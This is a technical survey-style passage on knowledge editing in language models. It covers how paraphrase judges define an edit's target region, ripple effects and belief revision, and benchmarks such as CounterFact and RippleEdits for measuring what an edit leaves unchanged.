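How reliably a language model paraphrases depends on the kind of rewriting. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators accepted 92.1% of GPT-4o's paraphrases for the easiest of five kinds and 33.4% for the hardest. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the acceptance rate ranged from 88.7% to 38.5%. Annotators rejected some paraphrases for unrealistic phrasing, so not every rejection reflects a change of meaning. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three people checked 328 pairs covering 29 kinds of paraphrase and judged that 319 (97.3%) kept the original task. They belonged to the same research group, though they judged the pairs before seeing any results. At that rate, about 180 of the 6,554 items in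 the full dataset would change the task.

### Models that judge paraphrases

A judge can accept wordings that no generator would have written, but it also accepts some pairs that differ in meaning and rejects some that mean the same. Pairs that share nearly all their words are known to be difficult. For example, "The Eiffel Tower moved from Paris to Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower moved from Rome to Paris" contain the same words but differ in meaning. PAWS is a dataset of 108,463 pairs with high word overlap, built partly by swapping words in this way. According to *KurdSTS* (2025), training models such as BERT on PAWS raised their accuracy on difficult paraphrase tasks from under 40% to 85%.

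Skill at judging PAWS pairs transfers poorly to other data. In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, on PAWS. It misjudged only 15.2% of the pairs in a translated version of the dataset, but it accepted as paraphrases 46.6% of pairs from a different source that people had rated 3 or lower on a similarity scale from 0 to 5. Llama 3 8B, without that training, misjudged between 33% and 45% of the translated PAWS pairs, depending on the prompt. Rejecting every translated pair would have misjudged 44%.

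Llama also made simple mistakes. Under all three main prompts, it classified "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" as not being paraphrases. An oracle that consistently made this mistake would leave passive versions of an edited prompt out of the region.

Differences in length mislead entailment models. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, gave NLI models 1,000 pairs of correct answers to the same question of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is ..." The average similarity score was 0.29. Pairs of a full sentence and the bare answer scored 0.27. A sentence encoder instead rated answers with different meanings as similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed.

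To fix this, they train an encoder that takes the question together with each answer as input. Training moves correct answers to a question closer together and incorrect ones farther away, much as PENME's projector does with paraphrases and unrelated prompts. Replacing the standard comparisons with this encoder raised the average score for detecting wrong answers to 0.76, from 0.68 for the strongest baseline. An oracle for edits would need different training data, because it has to decide when two questions call for the same answer, while this encoder learns when two answers to one question agree.

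Language-model judges agree fairly well with people in recent tests:

- For *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-4o and human annotators agreed on 94% of cases about whether a rewording kept the question answerable in the same way. On a five-point scale their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.678, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had Qwen2.5 models score how far five responses agreed in meaning. They matched the consensus of two experts exactly on 66% of 100 lists, and came within one point on 91%.
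- *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared two-way entailment clusters with clusters that people had made, and found agreement on 80% to 89% of pairs.

If 90% of the rewordings in a test keep their meaning, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, so raw agreement can overstate a judge's ability. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether pairs from a news dataset were semantically equivalent. Its precision (the share of accepted pairs that were paraphrases) was 0.77 and its recall (the share of paraphrases it accepted) was 0.71, for an F1 score of 0.74. About two-thirds of the pairs in that dataset are paraphrases, so accepting every pair would give a higher F1, 0.80.

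Guan and colleagues also swapped the two sentences in each pair, and the F1 fell to 0.72. Random variation between runs might explain such a small change, but a judge that reads two sentences in order may give a different answer when they are swapped. The two-way test avoids this problem because it checks both directions.

A judge model's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the judges' prompts in four ways that people considered equivalent, and the verdicts agreed poorly across the versions. Two editors who use the same model with different instructions can therefore get different verdicts on whether two inputs mean the same.

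### The base rate

The share of wrong members in a judge's region depends on both the judge's error rates and the proportion of candidates that are true paraphrases. If 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts are true paraphrases, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity accepts 90 of them, along with 45 of the other 900 prompts. A third of the 135 prompts in its region then don't belong.

The table repeats the calculation with error rates from *PARAPHRASUS*. Sensitivity comes from its two datasets of known paraphrases, and specificity from its five datasets of known non-paraphrases.

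| Judge | True members | False members | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B, asked if the pair are "paraphrases" | 88 | 84 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B, asked if they are "semantically equivalent" | 59 | 11 | 15% |
| XLM-R trained on PAWS | 82 | 270 | 77% |

Changing one phrase in the prompt cuts the share of wrong members from about half to 15%, but also removes a third of the true ones. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and newer judges should do better. But to keep the share of wrong members below 5% while accepting 90 true paraphrases, a judge would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

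A smaller share of the region is wrong when most of the candidates are true paraphrases. If 800 of the 1,000 are, the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity accepts 720 of them and only 10 of the other 200, so 1.4% of the region is wrong. Faghih and colleagues probably filtered a pool of this kind, because their rewrites came from a model asked to preserve meaning. Their figures of 92% to 98% wouldn't carry over to a judge that screens everything users type.

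Requiring two judges to agree also helps if their errors differ. Michail and colleagues found that when at least one of their prompts was wrong, at least one other was right 92% of the time. Accepting a pair only if every prompt accepts it would remove most false members but also lose more true ones.

### Small steps that change the meaning

Farquhar and colleagues define sameness of meaning as an equivalence relation. Every sentence means the same as itself, the order of the two sentences doesn't matter, and if $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, then $a$ matches $c$. They rely on this last property, transitivity, when they compare a new answer only with the first member of a cluster, but the judgments of a language model or entailment classifier aren't guaranteed to be transitive.

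Consider four prompts:

1. The Eiffel Tower stands in
2. The Eiffel Tower was put up in
3. The Eiffel Tower was built in
4. The Eiffel Tower was completed in

A lenient judge might accept that the prompts in each neighbouring pair mean the same, but the answer to the first prompt is a city and the answer to the last is a year. Even the first pair is doubtful if the edit means that the tower moved, since it was built in Paris.

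The same thing happens with any similarity threshold. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a cosine of 0.80 as a common threshold for high similarity between sentence vectors. That allows an angle of up to about 37 degrees, so after two steps of that size the cosine between the first and last vectors can be as low as 0.28, and after three it can be −0.35.

A rule that accepts entailment in either direction isn't transitive, even with a perfect classifier. For part of their work, Farquhar and colleagues count two answers as the same if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other. All three answers land in one cluster if "1998" comes first, but in two clusters if "1 October 1998" comes first.

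An editor can avoid chains by comparing every candidate directly with the edited prompt, as Jia and colleagues did when they allowed only neighbours of the original word. The region then depends on the wording the editor started from, so someone who makes the same edit from "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" gets a region with different members.

Whether two texts mean the same sometimes depends on context. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers gave the exact date and others only the year, and the clustering counted them as different. Farquhar and colleagues think the difference probably didn't matter for that question, though it would in other contexts. Similarly, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" has a different answer in a conversation about the replica in Las Vegas. An oracle that reads only the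 two prompts can't detect this, so it would need the context as a third input.

### What a guarantee relative to an oracle says

With the region fixed, the condition on the edited model is

$$O(x, x_0) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{gap}_{\text{Rome}}(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every text } x$$

A proof would have to show that the oracle accepts no text on which another answer outscores "Rome", so the verifier must reason about the oracle and the edited model together. Farquhar and colleagues tried an entailment model that they call relatively lightweight. By their count it has 1.5 billion parameters, about four times as many as GPT-2 medium, which the transformer verifiers discussed earlier could handle only over tiny regions. Like the set that SERAC's classifier accepts, the oracle's region also has no simple shape that a verifier could start from. If the region is a list that a model wrote and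 a judge filtered, the editor can skip the proof and run the edited model on every entry.

Because the condition must hold "for every text", even the oracle's rarest mistakes also matter. Suppose, as before, that about $10^{17}$ ten-token prompts make sense, and that the oracle wrongly accepts one in a million. The region would then include about $10^{11}$ prompts that don't belong, and the condition would require "Rome" on all of them.

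Even unedited models often give different answers to paraphrases of the same question. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA trivia questions correctly in their original wording, but only 25.0% correctly in every accepted wording. Requiring a correct answer across the whole region therefore sets a higher standard for an edited fact than GPT-4.1 meets for many facts it learned in training.

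One argument for using an oracle is that a stated, repeatable test is better than an unstated notion of meaning. People also disagree about which inputs mean the same. For *PARAPHRASUS*, a semantics expert and a student independently labelled 338 very similar pairs and disagreed on 56. They couldn't settle 13 even after discussion, and counted those as non-paraphrases. A fixed oracle at least gives two research groups the same region, and they can measure how often its labels differ from people's.

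The reply is sound as long as the oracle is fixed. The definition has to include the model's exact version, its instructions, the order of the two texts, any threshold, and a setting that removes randomness from its output. If a company hosts the model and later withdraws it, nobody can apply the definition anymore. A fixed oracle can also be biased, for example by consistently rejecting passive sentences. But an editor who discovers this can add the passive prompts by hand and publish the longer definition.

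## Should the region include the consequences of the edited fact?

After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, someone may ask the model which country the tower is in. A test for rephrasings would leave this question out of the target region, because it is about something different from the edited prompt. The seemingly obvious answer, "Italy", depends on Rome being in Italy, which the edit request doesn't mention. Questions about the tower's past are even harder, because the request also doesn't specify whether the tower moved to Rome or was always there.

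### The narrow region and the wide one

The narrow region contains the edited statement and its rephrasings, as in Wang and colleagues' definition. It is appealing because the edit request determines every answer in it. In the strict version, everything else belongs to the preserved set, so the edited model must still answer "France" when asked for the country. A looser version puts the country question in neither set and leaves its answer unconstrained.

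The wide region adds every question whose answer changes because of the edit. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *MQuAKE* that an edit succeeds only if the model also answers these questions correctly. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Users will ask such questions, and a model that places the Eiffel Tower in both Rome and France contradicts itself.

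It isn't always clear who holds which view. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the narrow view to the paper that introduced SERAC, but Hase and colleagues cite the same paper among those that aim to keep an edited model logically consistent.

### Consequences as test questions

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, change or delete to reflect the world after the edit. The paper's benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of test. The examples below apply them to the tower.

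| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Rome is in Italy, so the tower is in Italy |
| Compositionality I (facts about the new object) | The mayor of the tower's city is the mayor of Rome |
| Compositionality II (facts about another subject) | The most famous tower by Gustave Eiffel's company is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | "La Tour Eiffel" is in Rome |
| Preservation | If an edit adds an architect, the existing ones remain |
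| Relation specificity | The tower is still made of iron |

The first four tests contain inputs that belong in the target region, and the other two contain inputs that belong in the preserved set. Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or object. For each of 54 relations, they wrote by hand a list of the relations that depend on it and a rule for deriving the new answers. They treat any relation missing from the list as independent, so its answer must stay the same after the edit. For example, if the list for "location" omitted "owner", a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would still have to name the City of Paris as its owner.

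Cohen and colleagues checked 200 queries and found all of them sound, meaning that the entity types matched. A query such as "The capital of Hilary Clinton is" would have failed. The check didn't establish that the expected answers follow from the edits, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

The 2023 experiments counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% across the tests. These averages include questions that used other names for the subject, where accuracy never fell below 86.8%, so they hide much weaker results on real consequences. With GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of composition. On LLaMA, putting the edit in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing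 the weights, scored 29 points higher than ROME.

Zhong and colleagues test consequences with questions that chain two to four facts. One question is about the city where the employer of the creator of *WALL-E* has its headquarters. The edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the correct answer changes from Emeryville to Beijing. After they edited GPT-J with ROME, the model recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the chained questions, compared with 40.5% of the original versions before the edits. Asking it to reason step by step raised the 7.4% to 19.9%.

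An edit's consequences also depend on which other edits are in force. Suppose one edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome and a second moves Rome from Italy to France, an example that Cohen and colleagues use. The Eiffel Tower is then in France again. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that, in the 3,000-question sample of MQuAKE that most tests used, edits belonging to other questions invalidated the expected answers to 998 questions. Zhong and colleagues corrected their sample in September 2024.

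### One set that must change and one that must not

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, build two separate sets for each edit. One contains related facts that must change, which they derive with logical rules, much as *ChainEdit* (2025) does. The other contains nearby facts that must not change. They then measure the share of the first set that gets its new answer and the share of the second that the model answered correctly before the edit but not after. On RippleEdits with GPT-J, the rates were:

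| Editor | Related facts that changed correctly | Preserved facts damaged |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

The damage rates are conservative because the total includes facts the model never knew, which can't count as damaged. AlphaEdit did the most damage, so the subspace of keys it protects seems to leave out many facts close to the edit.

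Their own editor, JNO, plans the outputs for all the related facts together and abandons the edit if too many of the planned outputs fail to produce the right answers. On LLaMA3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation, against 63.1% for the best competitor, and it abandoned 3.7% of the requested edits. Planning the outputs together matters because one weight matrix has to produce them all. If two facts have keys $k_i$ and $k_j$ and need outputs $v_i$ and $v_j$, then

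$$\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert \le \lVert W + \Delta \rVert \, \lVert k_i - k_j \rVert$$

where $W + \Delta$ is the edited matrix. The bound is zero for prompts that share a key, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", so only later layers can separate "Rome" from "Italy".

Huang and colleagues also audited the sets, checking up to six facts for each of 200 edits per dataset. On average, 89.7% of the sets contained no invalid or conflicting facts among those checked. If an editor used these sets as a specification, about one edit in ten would have at least one wrong requirement.

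### Why the edit alone does not determine its consequences

Liu and colleagues use formal logic to explain why such requirements are hard to get right. Let $K$ be the set of statements a system accepts and $E$ the edit. For any set of statements $S$, the deductive closure $B(S)$ is everything that follows from $S$. They assume that $K$ is closed, so the system already accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. The editor chooses a deduction anchor $A$, a subset of $K$ that stays true throughout the edit. The system then drops every statement that the anchor and the edit together refute:

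$$K^D = \{p \in K : \neg p \in B(A \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = B\big((K \setminus K^D) \cup E\big)$$

$K'$ is what the system accepts after the edit. Liu and colleagues call $B(A \cup E)$ the editing boundary. It contains everything that follows from the edit and the facts held fixed.

Suppose $K$ includes "The Eiffel Tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy", and the logic has two rules: a thing in a city is in that city's country, and nothing is in two countries. The new statement, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", is consistent with each old statement alone but not with both together.

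| Anchor | What the edit removes | Country of the tower afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Neither statement | Both France and Italy |
| "Rome is in Italy" | "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | Italy |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | "Rome is in Italy" | France |

With an empty anchor, the system contains a contradiction. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so $K'$ contains all statements. Liu and colleagues call this knowledge explosion, and they prove that it happens for any edit that conflicts with a combination of old statements but with none of them individually. The theorem applies to the strict narrow region, which requires both "Rome" and "France". It does not apply to the looser version, which requires nothing about the country.

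They also consider the largest anchor, which contains every old statement that the edit doesn't refute by itself. They attribute this choice to Cohen and colleagues and conclude that it leads to explosion too, but their proof mistakenly treats this anchor as consistent with the edit. The anchor already contradicts the edit, so under their formula $B(A \cup E)$ contains every statement, $K^D$ is the whole of $K$, and $K'$ contains only the edit and what follows from it. The largest anchor is still unusable, because the system loses everything else it knew. The attribution to Cohen and colleagues is also doubtful. Their handwritten rule for locations changes the tower's country and leaves Rome's alone, which amounts to choosing the second row of the table.

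Liu and colleagues prove that some workable anchor always exists by going through the old statements one by one and keeping each that is consistent with the edit and with those already kept. If "The Eiffel Tower is in France" comes first, the procedure keeps it and drops "Rome is in Italy". This guarantees a consistent result, but not necessarily the one the editor wants.

### Real models are not closed under deduction

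Liu and colleagues say that closure may be only approximately true of current language models. Zhong and colleagues' data suggest that it may not be even approximately true of GPT-J. They kept only questions for which GPT-J could recall every fact in the chain, and counted a question as correct if GPT-J answered any of three wordings correctly. Before any editing, GPT-J still failed 59.5% of these questions. A model that often fails to combine facts it can recall won't derive every statement from one contradiction.

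A model also can't give both "France" and "Italy" a probability above one half as the next token. Liu and colleagues therefore predict that conflicting facts make a model uncertain. To test this, they put a false statement in the prompt, that city A is near a city in another country, and asked which country A is in. The models became less confident in their top answer, and the drop was larger in models that reason better. But some doubt is reasonable when the prompt places Paris near Tokyo, and the test didn't change any weights.

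Cohen and colleagues' error analysis bears more directly on edited models. Among 200 questions that each of three models got wrong after a ROME edit, the model gave the old answer 20.5% to 27% of the time. Another 31% to 45% of the time, it declined to answer, for example by writing "unknown" or "a mystery". The remaining answers were wrong objects or unrelated text. The refusals are consistent with the predicted uncertainty, though damage from the edit could also produce them.

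The theorem is therefore better read as a condition on specifications than as a prediction of model behavior. A specification that requires "Rome" for the tower's location, "Italy" for Rome's country and "France" for the tower's country is inconsistent whether or not the model combines these facts. The inconsistency should cause more problems in practice as models get better at combining facts.

### Editing an event

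Liu and colleagues propose replacing the bare fact with a description of an event, such as "In 2024, engineers dismantled the Eiffel Tower and rebuilt it in Rome." This implies that the tower was in Paris before 2024 and gives no reason to think that Rome left Italy. To build a benchmark, they had GPT-3.5-turbo discard the roughly 7,000 CounterFact edits that couldn't happen in the future and write an event for each of the others. Each event comes with five questions, including one that the description doesn't answer, for which the correct reply is "I don't know".

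LLaMA2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 events at once to recite the event before answering. On text completions about related facts, it scored 0.501 out of 1 for consistency with the edit, compared with 0.320 for the unedited model and 0.340 after ordinary fine-tuning. It was poor at recognising when a question had no answer, with F1 scores of 0.27 on completions and 0.31 on questions.

An event is a change, so it doesn't suit a correction. If the tower was always in Rome and the model was wrong, there is no event to describe. *Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) distinguishes updated, corrective and historical knowledge, and describes a dataset that pairs each update with one question about the past and one about the present.

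### When a consequence is only probable

Philosophers study how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, a problem they call belief revision. Hase and colleagues treat model editing as a case of this problem. Under the classical theory, from 1985, an agent facing a conflict should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. That favours keeping "Rome is in Italy", since giving it up would disturb far more facts than changing the location of one tower. But the theory doesn't always help. If a reliable source says only that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and Hase and colleagues see no agreed way to assign probabilities to these options.

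They therefore built an artificial world in which the right probabilities are known. They trained a transformer with 83 million parameters on sentences about it, and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model counts how often each answer occurs, adding one to every count so that no answer starts at zero. An edit adds $n$ further observations of the new answer. Suppose there are 100 possible cities and the training text places the tower in Paris 20 times and never anywhere else. The probability of Rome after the edit is

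$$\frac{1 + n}{100 + 20 + n}$$

which is 0.89 for $n = 1{,}000$ and reaches 0.95 only at $n = 2{,}260$. The strength of an edit therefore depends on the weight of the new evidence and on how much evidence the model has seen for the alternatives.

For a fact $o_d$ that depends on the edited one, the Bayesian model averages over all the possible values $o_u$ of the edited fact:

$$p(o_d) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\, p(o_u)$$

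If the edited fact is where somebody studied, the formula gives the probability of each occupation. Applying it to the tower in 1950 would require the probability that the edit describes a move. If that probability is 0.7, "Paris" should get about 0.7. A positive logit gap is then the wrong test, because a model that gives "Paris" 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would both pass.

Hase and colleagues edited their model by fine-tuning and compared its answers with the Bayesian model's. The edited model gave the new answer to every edited prompt, and its accuracy on other subjects barely changed. But on dependent questions whose most likely answer should also have changed, its accuracy was 1%. The model is small and handled "not", "and" and "or" poorly even before editing, so this figure may not hold for larger models. Still, the result shows that an edit can pass tests on the edited prompts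 and on other subjects while missing almost all of its probable consequences.

### What the specification must state

The target region can include a consequence only if the specification states what the consequence depends on. The tower's country depends on the anchor fact that Rome is in Italy. Answers to questions about the past depend on whether the edit is a change or a correction and, if it is a change, when it happened. The specification must also give the other edits in force, the rules for deriving consequences and the number of steps to follow. For a consequence that is only probable, it must give a target probability with a tolerance instead of a positive logit gap.

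The table gives the required answers to five prompts. The last two columns keep "Rome is in Italy" fixed, and "open" means that the specification doesn't determine the answer.

| Prompt | The pair alone | Moved in 2024 | Always in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | open | Italy | Italy |
| In 1950, the Eiffel Tower stood in | open | Paris | Rome |
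| The world's fair for which the Eiffel Tower was built took place in | open | Paris | open |
| The Eiffel Tower belongs to the city of | open | open | open |

If the tower was always in Rome, either the fair took place there too or the company built the tower for some other purpose. The editor can specify which by adding a fact to the anchor. Otherwise, the prompt should be in neither set, since even the old answer may now be wrong.

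## What should an edit leave unchanged, and how is that tested?

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should leave the Louvre in Paris, and it shouldn't change how the model explains photosynthesis. Under the strictest definition, everything outside the target region $T$ belongs to the preserved set, so the edited model $f'$ must satisfy

$$f'(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \notin T$$

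A gate guarantees unchanged behavior by construction on the inputs it rejects. For a change to the weights, the only direct check is to run both models on every input outside $T$, and there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts alone. The editor would also need to know exactly where $T$ ends.

### From every input to an average

In their survey, Wang and colleagues define the locality of an edit as the average agreement between the two models over everything outside the target region, which is the probability

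$$\Pr_{x \notin T}\big[f'(x) = f(x)\big]$$

The survey points out that this set of inputs is too large to average over. Researchers therefore choose a set $O_e$ of out-of-scope inputs for each edit $e$ and compute the share on which the two outputs match:

$$\frac{|\{x \in O_e : f'(x) = f(x)\}|}{|O_e|}$$

Locality is an average, so it depends on how often each input occurs, which the first formula does not specify. Suppose that one user question in 50,000 asks where a Paris landmark is. An edit that made the model place all those landmarks in Rome but changed no other answers would have a locality of 0.99998 over all user questions.

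The formula also needs a rule for when two outputs are the same. ROME adds some fraction of its change to almost every activation, so probabilities shift at least slightly on almost every input. Its locality is therefore close to 0 if the probabilities must be identical, but may be close to 1 if only the most probable token must stay the same.

### Random questions and chosen neighbours

The simplest choice of $O_e$ is a random question, which is what zsRE provides. Meng and colleagues found that this test barely detects damage. They compared several methods of editing GPT-2 XL on both zsRE and CounterFact, whose test prompts are much closer to the edit. The methods included KE, from De Cao and colleagues, and MEND, which both train a second network to predict the weight change.

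| Editor | zsRE: unrelated question correct | CounterFact: neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 23.2% | 40.4% |
| KE | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| MEND | 24.1% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 24.2% | 75.4% |

The editor in the table that does worst on zsRE loses one point there and 38 on CounterFact. Meng and colleagues explain the small zsRE loss by noting that its unrelated questions come from a huge range of facts. Bleed-over, the spread of an edit to facts it shouldn't touch, is most likely among related subjects. Another cause is that the unedited model gets three-quarters of the zsRE questions wrong, and an accuracy test can't detect damage on a question the model already got wrong.

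CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects that share the edited relation and the old answer. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, Meng and colleagues query Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other things in Paris, put their names into hand-written templates, and sample ten of the resulting prompts. They expect these subjects' activations to be close to the edited subject's, where a linear method such as ROME is most likely to do harm.

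One record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Its neighbourhood prompts include "The native language of Montesquieu is" and "The mother tongue of Léon Blum is". The ten prompts cover only eight people, because the politician François Bayrou appears three times.

Let $P'$ be the edited model's probabilities, $o$ the old answer and $o^*$ the new one. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which

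$$P'(o) > P'(o^*)$$

and the neighbourhood magnitude is the average of $P'(o) - P'(o^*)$. Neither compares the edited model with the original, so a score means little without the original's score beside it. Unedited GPT-J scores 83.0%, which means that it already prefers the false answer on about one prompt in six. Ordinary fine-tuning made every edit succeed on GPT-J and left the neighbourhood score at 10.3%.

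An edited model's answer can also match the original model's and still be wrong. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the KE and MEND versions also placed Millikan in medicine, while the ROME version still placed him in astronomy. The locality formula counts ROME's answer as a success because it matches the original model's.

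*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* checks only whether the edited model keeps the base model's predictions on out-of-scope questions, so it doesn't need the correct answers. For an edit about what type of submarine the USS Lawrence was, an easy test question is which continent Mount Whillans is on. The hard test samples questions whose sentence embeddings have a high cosine similarity to that of the edited question, such as the same question about the USS Sumner. Unlike neighbourhood prompts, these questions can have any answer.

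### What the scores leave out

A neighbourhood score uses the probabilities of only two tokens out of tens of thousands. The table below gives invented probabilities for the token after "The Louvre is in", with all remaining tokens grouped into one entry.

| Model | Paris | Rome | Vatican | Others | Passes? | Magnitude | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.34 | yes | 0.55 | 0 |
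| Edit A | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.34 | yes | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Edit B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.34 | yes | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Edit C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | yes | 0.15 | 0.90 |

All four models pass. Edit B leaves the right answer most probable but halves its probability, which would matter to an application that samples its answers. Edit C makes "Vatican" the most probable answer, yet it still passes on the neighbourhood score. The magnitude drops for both edits, but it drops less for C, which makes C look less harmful than B. Only the KL divergence from the original model puts them in a sensible order.

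Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, proposed this KL divergence as a third metric:

$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{P'(w)}$$

The divergence is a sum over the whole vocabulary, but the printed values are too small to be that sum. In one of the paper's tests with GPT-J, ROME changes the average magnitude from 0.11 to −0.12. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates the two kinds of difference, this shift requires an average divergence of at least 0.026, but the printed value is 0.000018. The software probably divided the sum by the vocabulary size, about 50,000, which would make the real divergence around 0.9. Comparisons between editors still hold.

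Many neighbourhood prompts also compare two unlikely next words. For example, "François Bayrou, a native" is more naturally followed by "of" than by "French". On CounterFact, unedited GPT-J gives the correct answer, on average, only about 7 percentage points more probability than the false one.

### When the prompt mentions the edited subject

Neighbourhood prompts never name the subject of the edit, so they don't test what happens when a conversation mentions that subject and then turns to something else. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call this problem "loud facts".

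Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edit statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. The Montesquieu prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still "French". They made one edit at a time with ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning caps the change to each weight in a single layer. The table gives the neighbourhood scores.

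| Editor | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 63% | 78% | 52% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 71% | 38% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 76% | 14% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 77% | 32% |

The added sentence lowers unedited GPT-J's score by 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent text. Damage from an edit should therefore be measured against the unedited model on the same prompts. For ROME on GPT-J, the gap is 4 points on CounterFact and 30 on CounterFact+. For MEMIT it is 1 and 23, and for constrained fine-tuning 4 and 9.

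This result is unsurprising given the geometry of ROME. Without the added sentence, the edit affects the prompt only through the keys of other names, which receive small fractions of the change. With the sentence, the prompt also contains the edited subject, whose key receives nearly the full change, and attention can carry that change to the end of the prompt.

Constrained fine-tuning scores best on CounterFact+, partly because its edits are weak. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, its edits carried over to only 47.9% of paraphrases, compared with 99.1% for ROME. An editor can score well on locality by changing little, so a locality score is informative only alongside a generality score.

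Larger models may not solve the problem. On CounterFact+, ROME lost 35 points with GPT-2 medium, 38 with GPT-2 XL and 30 with GPT-J. But all three models are small by current standards, and the experiments didn't include real dialogue or many simultaneous edits.

### Other facts about the same subject

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts also leave out other facts about the tower, such as its architect. RippleEdits includes such facts, and when Huang and colleagues tested ROME on it, the method damaged 65.9% of the GPT-J facts that should have been preserved, compared with a loss of about 4 points on CounterFact. The two figures measure different things, but the wide gap suggests that the neighbourhood prompts test one of the easier parts of what an edit should preserve.

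Some of this damage is unavoidable at the layer where the edit happens. Let $k_e$ be the edited key, $k_p$ a key to preserve, $d$ the absolute value of their cosine, and $D$ the change to the weight matrix. If $Dk_p = 0$, then $D$ acts only on the part of $k_e$ that is perpendicular to $k_p$, so

$$\lVert D k_e \rVert \le \lVert D \rVert \, \lVert k_e \rVert \sqrt{1 - d^2}$$

Huang and colleagues derive this bound and use it to limit how far their editor moves each output. For the same effect at $k_e$, a cosine of 0.9 between the keys requires a weight change at least 2.3 times as large as perpendicular keys would, and a cosine of 0.99 requires one at least 7.1 times as large. No weight change works at a cosine of 1, as with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", which share a key at "Tower".

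Across five editors, Huang and colleagues found that damage rose as the preserved keys got closer to the edited one, most clearly where the preserved keys were densely packed. They grouped edits by naturally occurring properties and did not vary those properties experimentally, so they treat the pattern as a correlation.

Some benchmarks do not test preservation. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared DocTER, their benchmark for edits supplied as whole documents, with six others. Two of these, ECBD and MQuAKE, have no locality test.

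### The same edits under different scoring rules

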